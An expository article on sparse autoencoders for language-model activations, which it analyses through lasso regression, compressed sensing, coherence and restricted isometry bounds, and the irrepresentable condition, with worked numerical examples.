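# What Variable Selection Theory Predicts About Sparse Dictionaries of Language Model Activations

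## Sparse dictionaries as a variable selection problem

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks produce their outputs, interpret those directions as the concepts or "features" that the model uses. Whether this interpretation is justified depends on when a method that keeps only a few of many candidate variables keeps the right ones. Statisticians have studied this question for decades under the name of variable selection.

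### Activations and superposition

Transformer language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a vector of d numbers, called the activation, for every token. The individual coordinates of this vector are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a layer of a small model with 512 coordinates, or neurons, and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

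The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than the activation has coordinates. Each feature has its own direction in the d-dimensional space, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its feature's strength. At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular, so with more than d features, some of the directions must overlap.

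Overlapping features can still be recovered, but this depends on sparsity (few features present at once) and a nonlinear decoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a very small example in which two features share a single coordinate. One pushes it to +1 and the other to −1, and each is present independently on a fraction p of inputs. A decoder that reads positive values as one feature and negative values as the other goes wrong only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If p is 1 in 100, this happens on one input in 10,000, and the decoder explains about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder never explains more than 50%, however rare the features are.

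A neuron that responds to several features is not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions don't overlap. Toy networks do learn superposed features, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

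### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If superposition does hold, the natural next step is to look for the directions. An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, a vector with one entry for each of m latents (the learned dictionary entries), where m is usually much larger than d. The decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation x̂:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

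x̂ = Dz + b

Here W is the encoder's weight matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The m columns of D, each of length one, are the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small on average over a very large number of tokens:

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which pushes entries of the code to exactly zero, and λ sets its strength. In their main example, Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of 4,096 directions for 512 neurons on 8 billion activations.

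*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) drops the penalty, so the training loss is the reconstruction error alone. Its TopK encoder keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, so the designer chooses the number of active latents directly. Gao et al. used this method to train an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

### Sparse regression and the lasso

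Regression predicts a response from a set of variables by giving each variable a coefficient. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues, 2008) uses a standard teaching example throughout, a dataset of 442 diabetes patients. The response is the progress of the disease after a year, and the ten variables are age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements. One aim is to predict the response, and another is to find a smaller set of variables that fits well, which would suggest that those variables matter to the disease.

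Trying every subset is possible with ten variables (there are 1,024 subsets) and out of the question with thousands. The lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, replaces the search with a penalty. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ(|β₁| + … + |βₚ|)

where y holds the responses and the columns of X hold the variables. When λ is large every coefficient is zero. As λ falls the variables enter, mostly one at a time; in the diabetes data body mass index and one of the blood measurements appear to be the most important. Ridge regression, an older method that penalises the squares of the coefficients, shrinks them all but leaves none at exactly zero, and so it selects nothing.

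Suppose that the variables have length one and are uncorrelated, that ordinary least squares gives coefficients of 3, −1.2 and 0.4, and that λ is 1. The lasso applies soft thresholding, which moves each coefficient towards zero by 1, stopping at zero, and so yields 2, −0.2 and 0. Hard thresholding keeps the largest coefficients unchanged and sets the others to zero, so keeping two yields 3, −1.2 and 0. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) explains that hard thresholding solves the best-subset problem exactly in this uncorrelated case. The two kinds of SAE differ in much the same way, because the L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients it keeps, while TopK leaves them unchanged.

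### Every token is its own regression

The lasso formula and the SAE loss are the same expression apart from the offset b. With the dictionary D fixed, finding the code for one activation is a regression problem, and the terms correspond as follows.

| Regression | Sparse dictionary |
|---|---|
| Response y | Activation x of one token, less the offset b |
| One observation | One coordinate of the activation |
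| Number of observations, n | Length of the activation, d |
| One variable (a column of X) | One dictionary direction (a column of D) |
| Number of variables, p | Number of directions, m |
| Coefficients β | Code z |
| Correlation between two variables | Cosine similarity of two directions |
| The relevant variables | The support: the features active on this token |

In Bricken and colleagues' example, each token gives a regression with 512 observations and 4,096 variables, and the training set contains 8 billion such regressions that all share one table of variables. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) makes this connection explicit. For a fixed dictionary, it takes the lasso solution as the ideal code and treats the encoder as learning to approximate that solution in a single pass.

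A case small enough to solve by hand has three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the activation is (2, 0). Its two coordinates supply two equations in three unknowns:

2 = z₁ − 0.5z₂ − 0.5z₃

0 = 0.87z₂ − 0.87z₃

The second equation forces z₂ and z₃ to be equal, but their shared value can be any number. The codes (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 2) all reproduce the activation exactly. Their absolute values sum to 2, 5 and 8, so an L1 penalty favours the code with one active direction. With λ at 0.5, the lasso returns (1.5, 0, 0), which is the right direction at a reduced strength only if the activation came from one feature. If the model had instead added all three directions with strengths 3, 1 and 1, the activation would have been the same and the lasso's answer would have been wrong. Sparsity is therefore an assumption about how the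 data arose, and a good fit cannot confirm it.

The translation is algebraically exact, but the setting differs from ordinary regression in ways that matter for the theory. A medical researcher can get more observations by recruiting more patients, but here the observations are the coordinates of an activation, and the model's architecture fixes their number, d. A billion more tokens would add a billion more regressions, each still with 512 observations. Results that establish correct selection "as the number of observations grows" therefore do not become more applicable when an SAE trains on more text, although more text can help in learning the dictionary. The noise also differs, because the standard analysis that Mairal and colleagues present assumes independent noise of equal size in every coordinate, but an SAE's residual includes any structure in the activation that the dictionary misses.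 There is little reason to expect that structure to look like independent noise.

### Predicting, estimating and selecting

Statisticians distinguish three meanings of "finding the right code". Prediction means that the reconstruction Dz is close to the true signal. Estimation means that the code itself is close to the true code. Selection, or support recovery, means that the code is nonzero in exactly the same entries as the true code. We can compare three candidate answers in the planar example, supposing that the true code is (2, 0, 0).

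| Code found | Reconstruction error | Distance from true code | Right support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1) | 0 | 1.73 | No |
| (1.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| (2, 0.01, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |

The code with the best reconstruction gives the worst account of what is going on, and the only code that selects the right direction has the worst reconstruction. Mairal and colleagues say that selection is usually the hardest goal and prediction the easiest. A code that is close to the truth reconstructs well, but good reconstruction does not always mean that the code is close to the truth.

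The same thing happens with real data. Two of the blood measurements in the diabetes study have a correlation of 0.90. Hesterberg and colleagues observe that when both enter the lasso model, their coefficients grow quickly in opposite directions and largely cancel, with little effect on the predictions. A doctor who used the coefficients to judge which measurement matters would be badly misled. The danger grows when variables far outnumber observations. In *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, Fan and Lv (2009) simulated 1,000 and then 10,000 unrelated variables, with 50 observations of each. By chance alone, a handful of the variables could closely match any given one, and a method that selects those variables in its place leads to the wrong scientific conclusion.

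Interpretability claims mostly depend on selection. Reporting that a latent for legal language is active on a token, and that a latent for deception is not, is a claim about the support, the set of active latents. The absence matters as much as the presence. Claims about how strongly the model represents something also depend on estimation. The training loss rewards prediction and sparsity, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, treats the recovery of a specified structure as a separate endpoint. Gao and colleagues give an extreme example. An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each possible activation, but it would reveal no structure.

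Hesterberg and colleagues allow that a few spurious variables do no harm in regression if their coefficients are small and the aim is prediction. The same argument applies to latents in a code like (2, 0.01, 0), where a reader could ignore the 0.01, but not to those in (3, 1, 1), where the extra entries are large and cannot be detected from the reconstruction.

Variable selection theory applies to recovering a feature's direction. Shi and colleagues distinguish this from showing that the network uses that direction in its computation, which would require intervening on the model even if selection were perfect.

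### Known dictionary, learned dictionary, known outcome

So far we have taken the dictionary as given. In practice, people who work with SAEs face three problems, each with its own body of theory.

The table of translations describes the problem of finding the code when the dictionary is known. Signal processing researchers call this sparse coding or, when the directions act as measurements of a hidden sparse vector, compressed sensing. The strongest guarantees are for this problem, and they depend on conditions on the dictionary, such as restricted isometry (mapping a sparse code through the dictionary must nearly preserve the code's length) and the irrepresentable condition (an absent direction must not overlap too much with the active ones taken together).

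Learning the dictionary is harder because the directions and the codes are both unknown. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field formulated the problem this way in 1996, for small patches of natural images. The objective can have many local minima, and even its best solution is never unique. Mairal and colleagues count the equivalent solutions, which arise because the m directions can come in any order and any direction can flip its sign if its coefficients flip too. Three directions give 48 equivalent solutions, or six if the codes may not be negative, as in a ReLU encoder. Identifiability theory concerns when these are the only variants. Even if the dictionary is identifiable, the codes may not be. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that some dictionaries, like the one in the planar example, permit different codes of equal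 accuracy for the same activations. Two training runs could therefore learn the same directions but differ in which latents are active.

Choosing which latents predict an outcome is, by contrast, an ordinary regression problem. The observations are labelled texts, the variables are the latents, and the response is a label such as positive or negative sentiment. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a procedure by Movva and colleagues: an SAE encodes each document, the lasso or a similar method picks the latents that best predict the outcome, and a language model describes each chosen latent in words. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) adds a limit on the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant latents among those chosen. Here, collecting more labelled texts adds observations, and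 the classical results on the lasso and on false discoveries apply in something like their original setting. However, those results concern the relation between latents and labels, and Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that a useful predictor need not be a variable that the language model uses.

All three problems have a difficulty that classical regression does not, because an SAE constructs its own candidate variables. In classical regression, the candidates are existing quantities such as body mass index, and the lasso can go wrong by selecting the wrong ones. An SAE latent may be a blend of two true features or a fragment of one, and in that case no choice among the candidates is correct. The statistician Ronald Hocking, whom Mairal and colleagues quote, warned in 1976 that the theory of subset selection assumes the candidates include every relevant variable, and that without this and good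 data a detailed analysis may be "a meaningless exercise". Mairal and colleagues add that learned dictionaries tend to contain strongly correlated directions, so the guarantees for a known dictionary do not automatically apply to them.

Another difference is that the number of active variables is a fact about the data in compressed sensing, whereas in an SAE, as Chaudhry and colleagues note, it is typically a design choice that trades reconstruction against readability. Setting k to 32 therefore doesn't show that 32 features were active. Researchers can compare the learned dictionary and the chosen k with the truth only in synthetic data, where they plant the features themselves.

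## Compressed sensing: how many active features one activation can reveal

Features are easiest to read out of an activation when the true dictionary is known, every activation is an exact sum of at most k of the dictionary's directions, and there is no noise. Compressed sensing theory explains fairly completely how large k can be in this case. The limit depends heavily on whether it must hold for the worst dictionary or only a typical one, and on the method used to read out the features.

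The running example here is a dictionary of m = 4,096 directions for activations of length d = 768, with k = 40 features active at once. Nelson and colleagues used these sizes in their experiments. As in the planar example, infinitely many codes fit an activation, and only sparsity can single one out.

### When two sparse codes collide

Two different codes z and z′ collide if they produce the same activation, Dz = Dz′, which means that D maps their difference to zero. If both codes are k-sparse, meaning they have at most k nonzero entries, their difference has at most 2k, so a collision requires a linearly dependent set of 2k or fewer directions. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, so k-sparse codes never collide if the spark is greater than 2k. The converse also holds. If 2k or fewer directions are linearly dependent, some weighted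 sum of them is zero with weights that are not all zero. Splitting the terms of that sum between the two sides of the equation, with at most k on each side, gives two different k-sparse codes for the same activation.

The three directions in a plane from the previous section have a spark of 3, because any two are independent and all three cancel in equal amounts. Since 3 exceeds 2k only for k = 1, two active features are already too many to guarantee a unique code. For example, the first two directions at strength 1 add up to (0.5, 0.87), which is also the third direction at strength −1. But this ambiguity requires a negative entry, which a ReLU code cannot have. With nonnegative codes, two active features are always identifiable in this example. Ambiguity starts at three, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, all three features at equal strength look the same as no feature at all. The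 classical theory allows both signs, so it can be too pessimistic about SAEs.

Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most 769 in the running example and k can be at most 384. Directions drawn at random from a continuous distribution reach this maximum with probability one. But the spark is of little practical use. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that it is typically intractable to compute, and for k = 40 a direct check would involve about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 directions. The spark also doesn't show whether directions are nearly dependent. Eighty directions can be independent and still almost cancel, in which case two very different codes give almost the same activation and a little noise hides the difference.

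### Coherence and the worst case

Coherence, written μ, is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different directions, and the running example has about 8.4 million pairs to check. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

then every k-sparse code is the only k-sparse code for its activation. It also has the smallest sum of absolute values among all codes that reproduce the activation, so a computer can find it by minimising that sum, a method called basis pursuit, without searching through subsets. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, use the same condition in the form μ < 1/(2k − 1).

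The proof is short. Let h be any change to the code that leaves the activation as it was, so that Dh = 0, and let ‖h‖₁ be the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Taking the inner product of Dh with direction i shows that hᵢ must cancel the contributions of all the other entries, each weighted by an overlap of at most μ. Therefore

|hᵢ| ≤ μ(‖h‖₁ − |hᵢ|), which rearranges to |hᵢ| ≤ ‖h‖₁ · μ/(1 + μ).

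No single entry of h makes up more than a share μ/(1 + μ) of the total change. Any k entries therefore make up at most k times that share, which is less than half when k satisfies the condition. Adding h to the true code can shrink the k active entries by less than half of the total change, while the inactive entries, which start at zero, grow by more than half of it. The sum of absolute values increases for every such h, so the true code has the smallest sum.

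How low can the coherence be? With more directions than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, and the Welch bound puts a figure on it. Arrange all the inner products between directions in an m × m matrix. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to m, and at most d of them are nonzero because the directions lie in d dimensions. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the least when those d are equal, which gives m²/d, and the squared entries of the matrix have the same sum. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal and dividing by the m(m − 1) remaining entries gives the smallest possible average squared overlap:

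μ² ≥ (m − d)/(d(m − 1)) = 3,328/(768 × 4,095) ≈ 0.00106

The coherence is therefore at least 0.0325, so the guarantee requires k < 15.9. Even the best possible dictionary of this size has a worst-case guarantee for at most 15 active features, well short of 40. A guarantee for 40 would require activations with about 2,500 coordinates.

A random dictionary does worse by this measure. Its overlaps have a standard deviation of about 1/√768 = 0.036 around zero, but the largest among 8.4 million pairs is near 0.2, so the guarantee covers only two or three active features. Shi and colleagues stress that this limits only the guarantee, and recovery may still succeed with more active features. When directions far outnumber the d dimensions, coherence alone can't guarantee recovery of more than roughly √d active features, but other arguments can guarantee more.

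### Restricted isometry and typical dictionaries

The restricted isometry property (RIP) replaces a condition on pairs with one on larger sets. A dictionary has the property at order s, with constant δ below 1, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s nonzero entries, where ‖z‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. At order 2k the inequality applies to the difference between any two k-sparse codes. That difference cannot map to zero, so the codes cannot collide. The inequality also controls near misses, which the spark does not. If δ is 0.5, two codes at distance 1 give activations at least 0.71 apart.

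Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao showed in 2005 that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code exactly when δ is small enough for sets of a small multiple of k directions. Coherence gives one way to show that δ is small, because δ at order s is at most (s − 1)μ. Hu and colleagues also use this bound. But it must be below 1 to be useful, and at order 80 even the Welch value of μ gives 79 × 0.0325 ≈ 2.6.

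The bound is so loose because it assumes that all the overlaps have the maximum size and the same sign. Suppose that 40 features are active at strength 1 in a random dictionary. In the worst case allowed by a coherence of 0.2, their overlaps with the direction of an inactive feature would add up to 8. Most of the overlaps are actually much smaller, and their signs are random, so they largely cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of √(40/768), or 0.23.

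For this reason, random dictionaries satisfy RIP with high probability once d reaches a constant times k log(m/k). Apart from the logarithm, this requirement grows in proportion to k, whereas the coherence argument requires d to grow with k². In the running example, k log(m/k) is about 185 (using natural logarithms), so 768 dimensions are enough if the constant is at most about four. Simulations suggest that they are enough. Nelson and colleagues generated noiseless data from a random dictionary of these sizes and trained several SAEs on them. In the best design, 99.7% of the latents active in either of two separately trained models were active in both, even though each model also had to learn the dictionary.

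A dictionary that satisfies RIP works for every k-sparse code, including one that an adversary picks. But the theorem shows only that such dictionaries are common among random draws. It gives no efficient way to confirm that a particular dictionary satisfies RIP. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, points out that this check is NP-hard. A trained dictionary is also not drawn at random, so the theorem's probability statement does not apply to it.

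### Linear readout needs many more dimensions

Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every activation, whereas a neuron in the next layer of a transformer takes one weighted sum of the activation and applies a simple function to it. A linear probe, the standard tool for testing whether activations carry a named property, does the same. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that are often both called the linear representation hypothesis. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, x = Dz. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a fixed probe vector bᵢ whose inner product with the activation is within a tolerance ε of the feature's strength, for every k-sparse code z with entries between −1 and 1.

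The second claim is stronger because of interference. The reading for feature i is

⟨bᵢ, x⟩ = zᵢ⟨bᵢ, dᵢ⟩ + the sum of zⱼ⟨bᵢ, dⱼ⟩ over the other active features j

and a linear readout has no means of removing the second part. In the running example, take a random dictionary, use each direction as its own probe, and let 40 features be active at strength 1. Readings for present features scatter around 1 and readings for absent features around 0, both with a standard deviation of about 0.23. A threshold at 0.5 catches nearly all of the 40. It also lets in about 58 of the 4,056 absent features, simply because there are so many of them. Keeping the 40 largest readings, as TopK does, is better but still admits about four absent features. A sparse coding algorithm can do better than either, because it looks for a set of features that jointly explain the activation.

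Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions linear accessibility requires. The total interference from k active features cannot exceed ε if every overlap is smaller than ε/k. Random directions achieve an overlap of μ when d is around (log m)/μ², so setting μ = ε/k shows that a dimension of order k² log m/ε² is sufficient.

Showing that nothing much cheaper exists is harder, because the probes may differ from the feature directions. Garg and colleagues arrange the inner products of all m probes with all m directions in a matrix, which has entries near 1 on the diagonal and a rank of at most d. By a theorem of the mathematician Noga Alon, a matrix like this with too low a rank must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal. The same is true of every submatrix for about m/4k features, so every group of that size contains a pair that interferes. Turán's theorem, a counting result about graphs,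 then implies that some single probe picks up more than ε/k from each of 2k other features. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, and switching on those k features produces an error above ε. The dimension must therefore be at least of order

(k²/log k) · log(m/k)

compared with k log(m/k) for nonlinear recovery.

Adding a bias and an increasing activation function such as ReLU does not change this growth. An increasing function preserves the order of the linear readings, so if its output separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, a threshold on the linear reading would also separate them. This argument applies to each latent of a ReLU encoder, but not to TopK, which compares latents with each other. The two-feature example from Shi and colleagues is consistent with the result because its decoder may fail on rare inputs, while Garg and colleagues require success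 on every combination of k features.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the gap with a million features, of which 100 are active. Nonlinear recovery then needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, and a typical transformer width of 4,096 lies between the two. These figures come from the two formulas with all constants dropped, so they show how the requirements scale and should not be taken as thresholds. The lower bound does not apply at these values because it requires a tolerance above √5 · k^1.5/√m, about 2.2 here, while a probe that always returns zero has an error of at most 1 on features between −1 and 1. For the running example, the formulas give about 185 and 2,000 dimensions, and the actual width again lies between them.

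If the constants are near 1, a language model could hold features that a sparse coding algorithm can recover but a linear probe cannot. A failed probe would then be weak evidence that a feature is absent. It is less clear whether the model itself could use such a feature, since its next layer also begins with a linear map.

### How far trained dictionaries depart from random ones

The coherence guarantee is close to useless for trained dictionaries. The codes of ReLU and TopK SAEs are nonnegative in practice, so an SAE has to learn two latents to represent both ends of a direction. Nelson and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues that found such nearly opposite pairs. A single pair brings the coherence close to 1, and the guarantee then covers only one active feature. Yet with nonnegative codes, the pair does no harm unless both latents are active together.

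Coherence also depends on the choice of coordinates. Multiplying all activations and directions by the same invertible matrix can change the angles between them, but it doesn't change which codes fit, so the spark stays the same. Garg and colleagues use a similar freedom when they add one vector to all the feature directions and another to all the probes. The directions can then be almost parallel and linear readout still works, though the required dimension has a larger constant. Real activations have something like this shared component. Hu and colleagues found that activations in several model families tend towards a dominant direction, which gives even unrelated activations a high cosine similarity, and that rescaling based on the average spread of the activations removes the effect.

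With this rescaling, Hu and colleagues tested a looser version of the coherence condition, in which quantiles replace the largest overlap and the largest number of active features. On Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, features from existing SAEs met the condition up to the 68.2% quantile on average, while individual neurons met it only up to the 0.5% quantile. Their own dictionaries, trained on the names of entities, reached 99.85%. But a quantile leaves out the most similar pairs, which are the most likely to be confused. The dictionaries with high scores were also large relative to the amount of data, which may bring them closer to the degenerate case of one latent per activation.

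Mendoza-Smith trained SAEs whose directions are each nonzero in only a few coordinates, which makes it possible to estimate how far a dictionary is from a provable guarantee. On activations from Pythia-70M, a small open language model, every dictionary missed the guarantee by a wide margin but still reconstructed the activations well. A dictionary can miss the guarantee and still find the right codes, but good reconstruction does not show that it has.

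The theorem by Nelson and colleagues shows that a stable dictionary can, in principle, have unstable codes. Their construction puts all m directions into a k-dimensional space. In a plane, for example, let the dictionary contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and the unit vectors along (2, 1) and (1, 2). The activation (3, 3) can be written as the first pair at strength 3 each or the second pair at strength about 2.24 each. Both codes are 2-sparse and exact, but they share no latents. The construction is contrived, since k directions are enough to describe a k-dimensional space, and the theorem does not show that trained dictionaries behave like this.

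Nelson and colleagues relax RIP to a condition they can measure. Their condition, approximate RIP, requires the dictionary to preserve lengths only on sets of directions formed by merging the supports of two inputs that actually occur. They merge two supports because one input's support could be mistaken for the other's. They measure the 2k latents with the largest encoder values on a single input instead of checking every such pair, reasoning that these latents are the most likely to interfere. The score is the sum of the squared overlaps between different latents' directions in this set, divided by the size of the set.

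Perpendicular directions score 0, and random ones should score about 79/768 = 0.103. Nelson and colleagues measured about 0.10 on synthetic data from a random dictionary. For standard TopK SAEs, they measured 0.183 on Pythia-160M and 0.163 on DINOv2, an image model. The Pythia score corresponds to an overlap of 0.048 between a typical pair of directions, compared with 0.036 for random directions. Trained dictionaries are thus somewhat more crowded than random ones where it matters.

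This score is an average, whereas RIP concerns the worst case. Suppose that 78 of 80 directions are perpendicular to all the others, and the remaining two have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The set scores 0.025, far better than random, although those two directions are nearly impossible to tell apart. The sets also come from the SAE's own encoder, so the score doesn't measure whether a set could be confused with a combination of features that the encoder never activates together.

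If two SAEs satisfy approximate RIP and reconstruct accurately, a theorem shows that their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, up to order and sign. The theorem also assumes that the supports are varied enough to isolate each latent, and that the strengths within each support vary in all k dimensions. (While formalising the proof with the help of an AI model, Nelson and colleagues discovered that the original version of this last assumption was too weak.) The theorem shows that the two models agree with each other, not that either matches the truth. It also requires very accurate reconstruction. For k = 40, its formula allows an error of less than 1% of the activation's length, even if the directions are perpendicular, while the error on Pythia-160M is around 40%. The theorem therefore explains why good conditioning should help, but its guarantee doesn't cover any of the trained dictionaries.

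The experiments give a better idea of how much conditioning matters. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs repeatedly and computed codes from each learned dictionary with orthogonal matching pursuit. At each step, this algorithm adds the direction closest to what is still unexplained, then refits all the strengths. All the SAEs in the table allow negative entries, and "with penalty" means training also penalised the overlap score.

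| Data and training | Overlap score | Agreement of directions (cosine) | Agreement of supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random directions | 0.106 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Synthetic, clustered directions, with penalty and a multi-step encoder | 0.230 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.183 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-160M, with penalty | 0.114 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| DINOv2 | 0.159 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| DINOv2, with penalty | 0.130 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

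Support agreement is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. With 40 active latents in each run, a value of 0.91 means the runs share about 38, and 0.40 means they share about 23.

Crowding in the dictionary, at least as this score measures it, seems to be a minor cause of the drop in agreement from 0.91 to 0.40. The penalty lowers Pythia's crowding score almost to the random level but restores only a small part of the lost agreement. The clustered synthetic dictionary is more crowded than Pythia's, yet its agreement is still 0.88.

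A bigger difference may be that the synthetic activations are exact sums of 40 directions. The strengths in the synthetic codes are also all large, because the simulation keeps only the 40 largest of 4,096 random values. In contrast, 40 latents leave a substantial part of a real activation unexplained, so several supports may fit it about equally well, and no property of the dictionary can prevent this. Nelson and colleagues mostly suspect the optimisation, and add that their dictionaries may be too small for the data. The learned directions also differ somewhat more between seeds on real data, which would change the supports even if sparse coding worked perfectly.

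When crowding makes a code ambiguous, the ambiguity affects only some latents. Two colliding codes differ only on directions involved in the cancellation, so a latent that belongs to no small dependent set has the same strength in both. An activation can therefore support a claim about a group of similar latents without supporting a claim about any one of them. For example, if a dictionary has five nearly interchangeable directions for legal language, the activation may not determine which of them are active, but it can still show that something legal is present and that an unrelated feature is absent.

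## The irrepresentable condition: when an absent feature is selected

Even when only one sparse code fits an activation, the lasso can return a different one. Basis pursuit must reproduce the activation exactly, but the lasso, like an SAE trained with an L1 penalty, allows a small error to reduce the sum of absolute values. Sometimes the code that minimizes the combined error and penalty includes a feature that is absent from the activation. The irrepresentable condition determines when this happens. It depends on which features are active, so in an SAE it can hold on one token and fail on the next.

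### Deriving the condition

Take the dictionary D as fixed, and suppose that the activation x is an exact sum of the directions in the true support S. Let D_S be the matrix of these k active directions, z_S their true strengths, ẑ the lasso's code and r = x − Dẑ the residual. At the minimum of the lasso objective, no small change to any entry of the code can lower it. A small change to entry j alters the reconstruction error at the rate d_jᵀr and the penalty at the rate λ, so these two must balance:

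d_jᵀr = λ · sign(ẑⱼ) for every entry that is not zero

|d_jᵀr| ≤ λ for every entry that is zero

Now suppose that the lasso has found exactly the right support, with the right signs s. The residual is then D_S(z_S − ẑ_S), and the first equation gives

ẑ_S = z_S − λ(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹s

r = λD_S(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹s

The absent features must satisfy the inequality with this residual. Both sides contain λ, which cancels:

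|d_jᵀD_S(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹s| ≤ 1 for every absent feature j

We call the quantity between the bars the joint overlap of the absent direction with the active ones. If its absolute value exceeds 1 for even one absent feature, no positive λ produces the right answer.

The name comes from the vector c = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀd_j, which holds the coefficients that best approximate the absent direction using the active ones. When all the signs are positive, the lasso can turn the absent feature on by a small amount ε and turn each active feature i down by cᵢε with almost no effect on the reconstruction. The penalty rises by λε for the new feature and falls by λε times the sum of the coefficients. This exchange lowers the total penalty when the coefficients add up to more than 1, so an absent direction is safe from selection when the active directions represent it poorly.

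*Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2013) credits the condition to Peng Zhao and Bin Yu (2006) and, independently, to Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann (2006), who used it to learn which variables in a large network depend directly on each other. It adds that statisticians already knew the lasso can select wrong variables even with unlimited observations.

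The weak form of the condition requires every joint overlap to be below 1. The strong form requires every joint overlap to be below 1 − η for some fixed margin η, because noise also correlates with absent directions and can cause a borderline one to be selected. Fan, Ke and Wang (2016), in *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection*, call Zhao and Yu's condition "sufficient and almost necessary". Without noise, "almost" is needed only for the case where the largest joint overlap is exactly 1, which the condition leaves undecided. Any joint overlap above 1 guarantees failure, and joint overlaps all below 1 guarantee success if the active features are strong enough to survive the shrinkage in the formula for ẑ_S.

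The signs of the true coefficients are usually unknown. Gauraha and Parui (2016), in *Constraints and Conditions*, therefore also give a version that must hold for every combination of signs, so the absolute values of the coefficients in c must sum to less than 1. Donoho and Elad's coherence condition for basis pursuit guarantees this. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) assumes the coherence condition in a theorem about SAE dictionaries whose codes come from orthogonal matching pursuit. Mendoza-Smith uses a less strict test that adds each direction's largest overlaps instead of multiplying the single largest one by k.

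Nonnegative codes make the condition much easier to satisfy. All the signs are +1, and an absent feature can only be turned up, so only large positive joint overlaps matter:

d_jᵀD_S(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹1 < 1

where 1 is a vector of ones. A direction opposite to an active one has a negative joint overlap and does no harm. Positive and negative overlaps also cancel. In the running example's random dictionary, the absolute overlaps of an absent direction with 40 active ones add up to about 1.15, so a typical absent direction fails the version for all signs. The signed sum has a standard deviation of only 0.23.

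### Two active features and one absent feature

Suppose that two perpendicular directions are active, both with strength 1, and that a third direction is absent but has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each. Because the active directions are perpendicular, D_SᵀD_S is the identity matrix and the joint overlap is simply 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. With λ = 0.1, the balance equations for three active entries are

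z₁ + 0.6z₃ = 0.9

z₂ + 0.6z₃ = 0.9

0.6z₁ + 0.6z₂ + z₃ = 1.1

and their solution is about (0.857, 0.857, 0.071). The lasso reports a feature that is not there. If the overlaps are 0.4 instead, the joint overlap is 0.8 and the lasso returns (0.9, 0.9, 0), which has the right support.

Tuning λ does not fix this when the overlaps are 0.6. While all three features are active, the false activation is 0.714λ, so a smaller penalty shrinks it without removing it. A larger penalty is worse, because only the false feature is active for λ between 0.7 and 1.2. A TopK encoder can make the same error without an L1 penalty. If it scores each direction by its inner product with the activation, the absent feature scores 1.2 and the two real ones score 1 each, so the encoder ranks the absent feature first.

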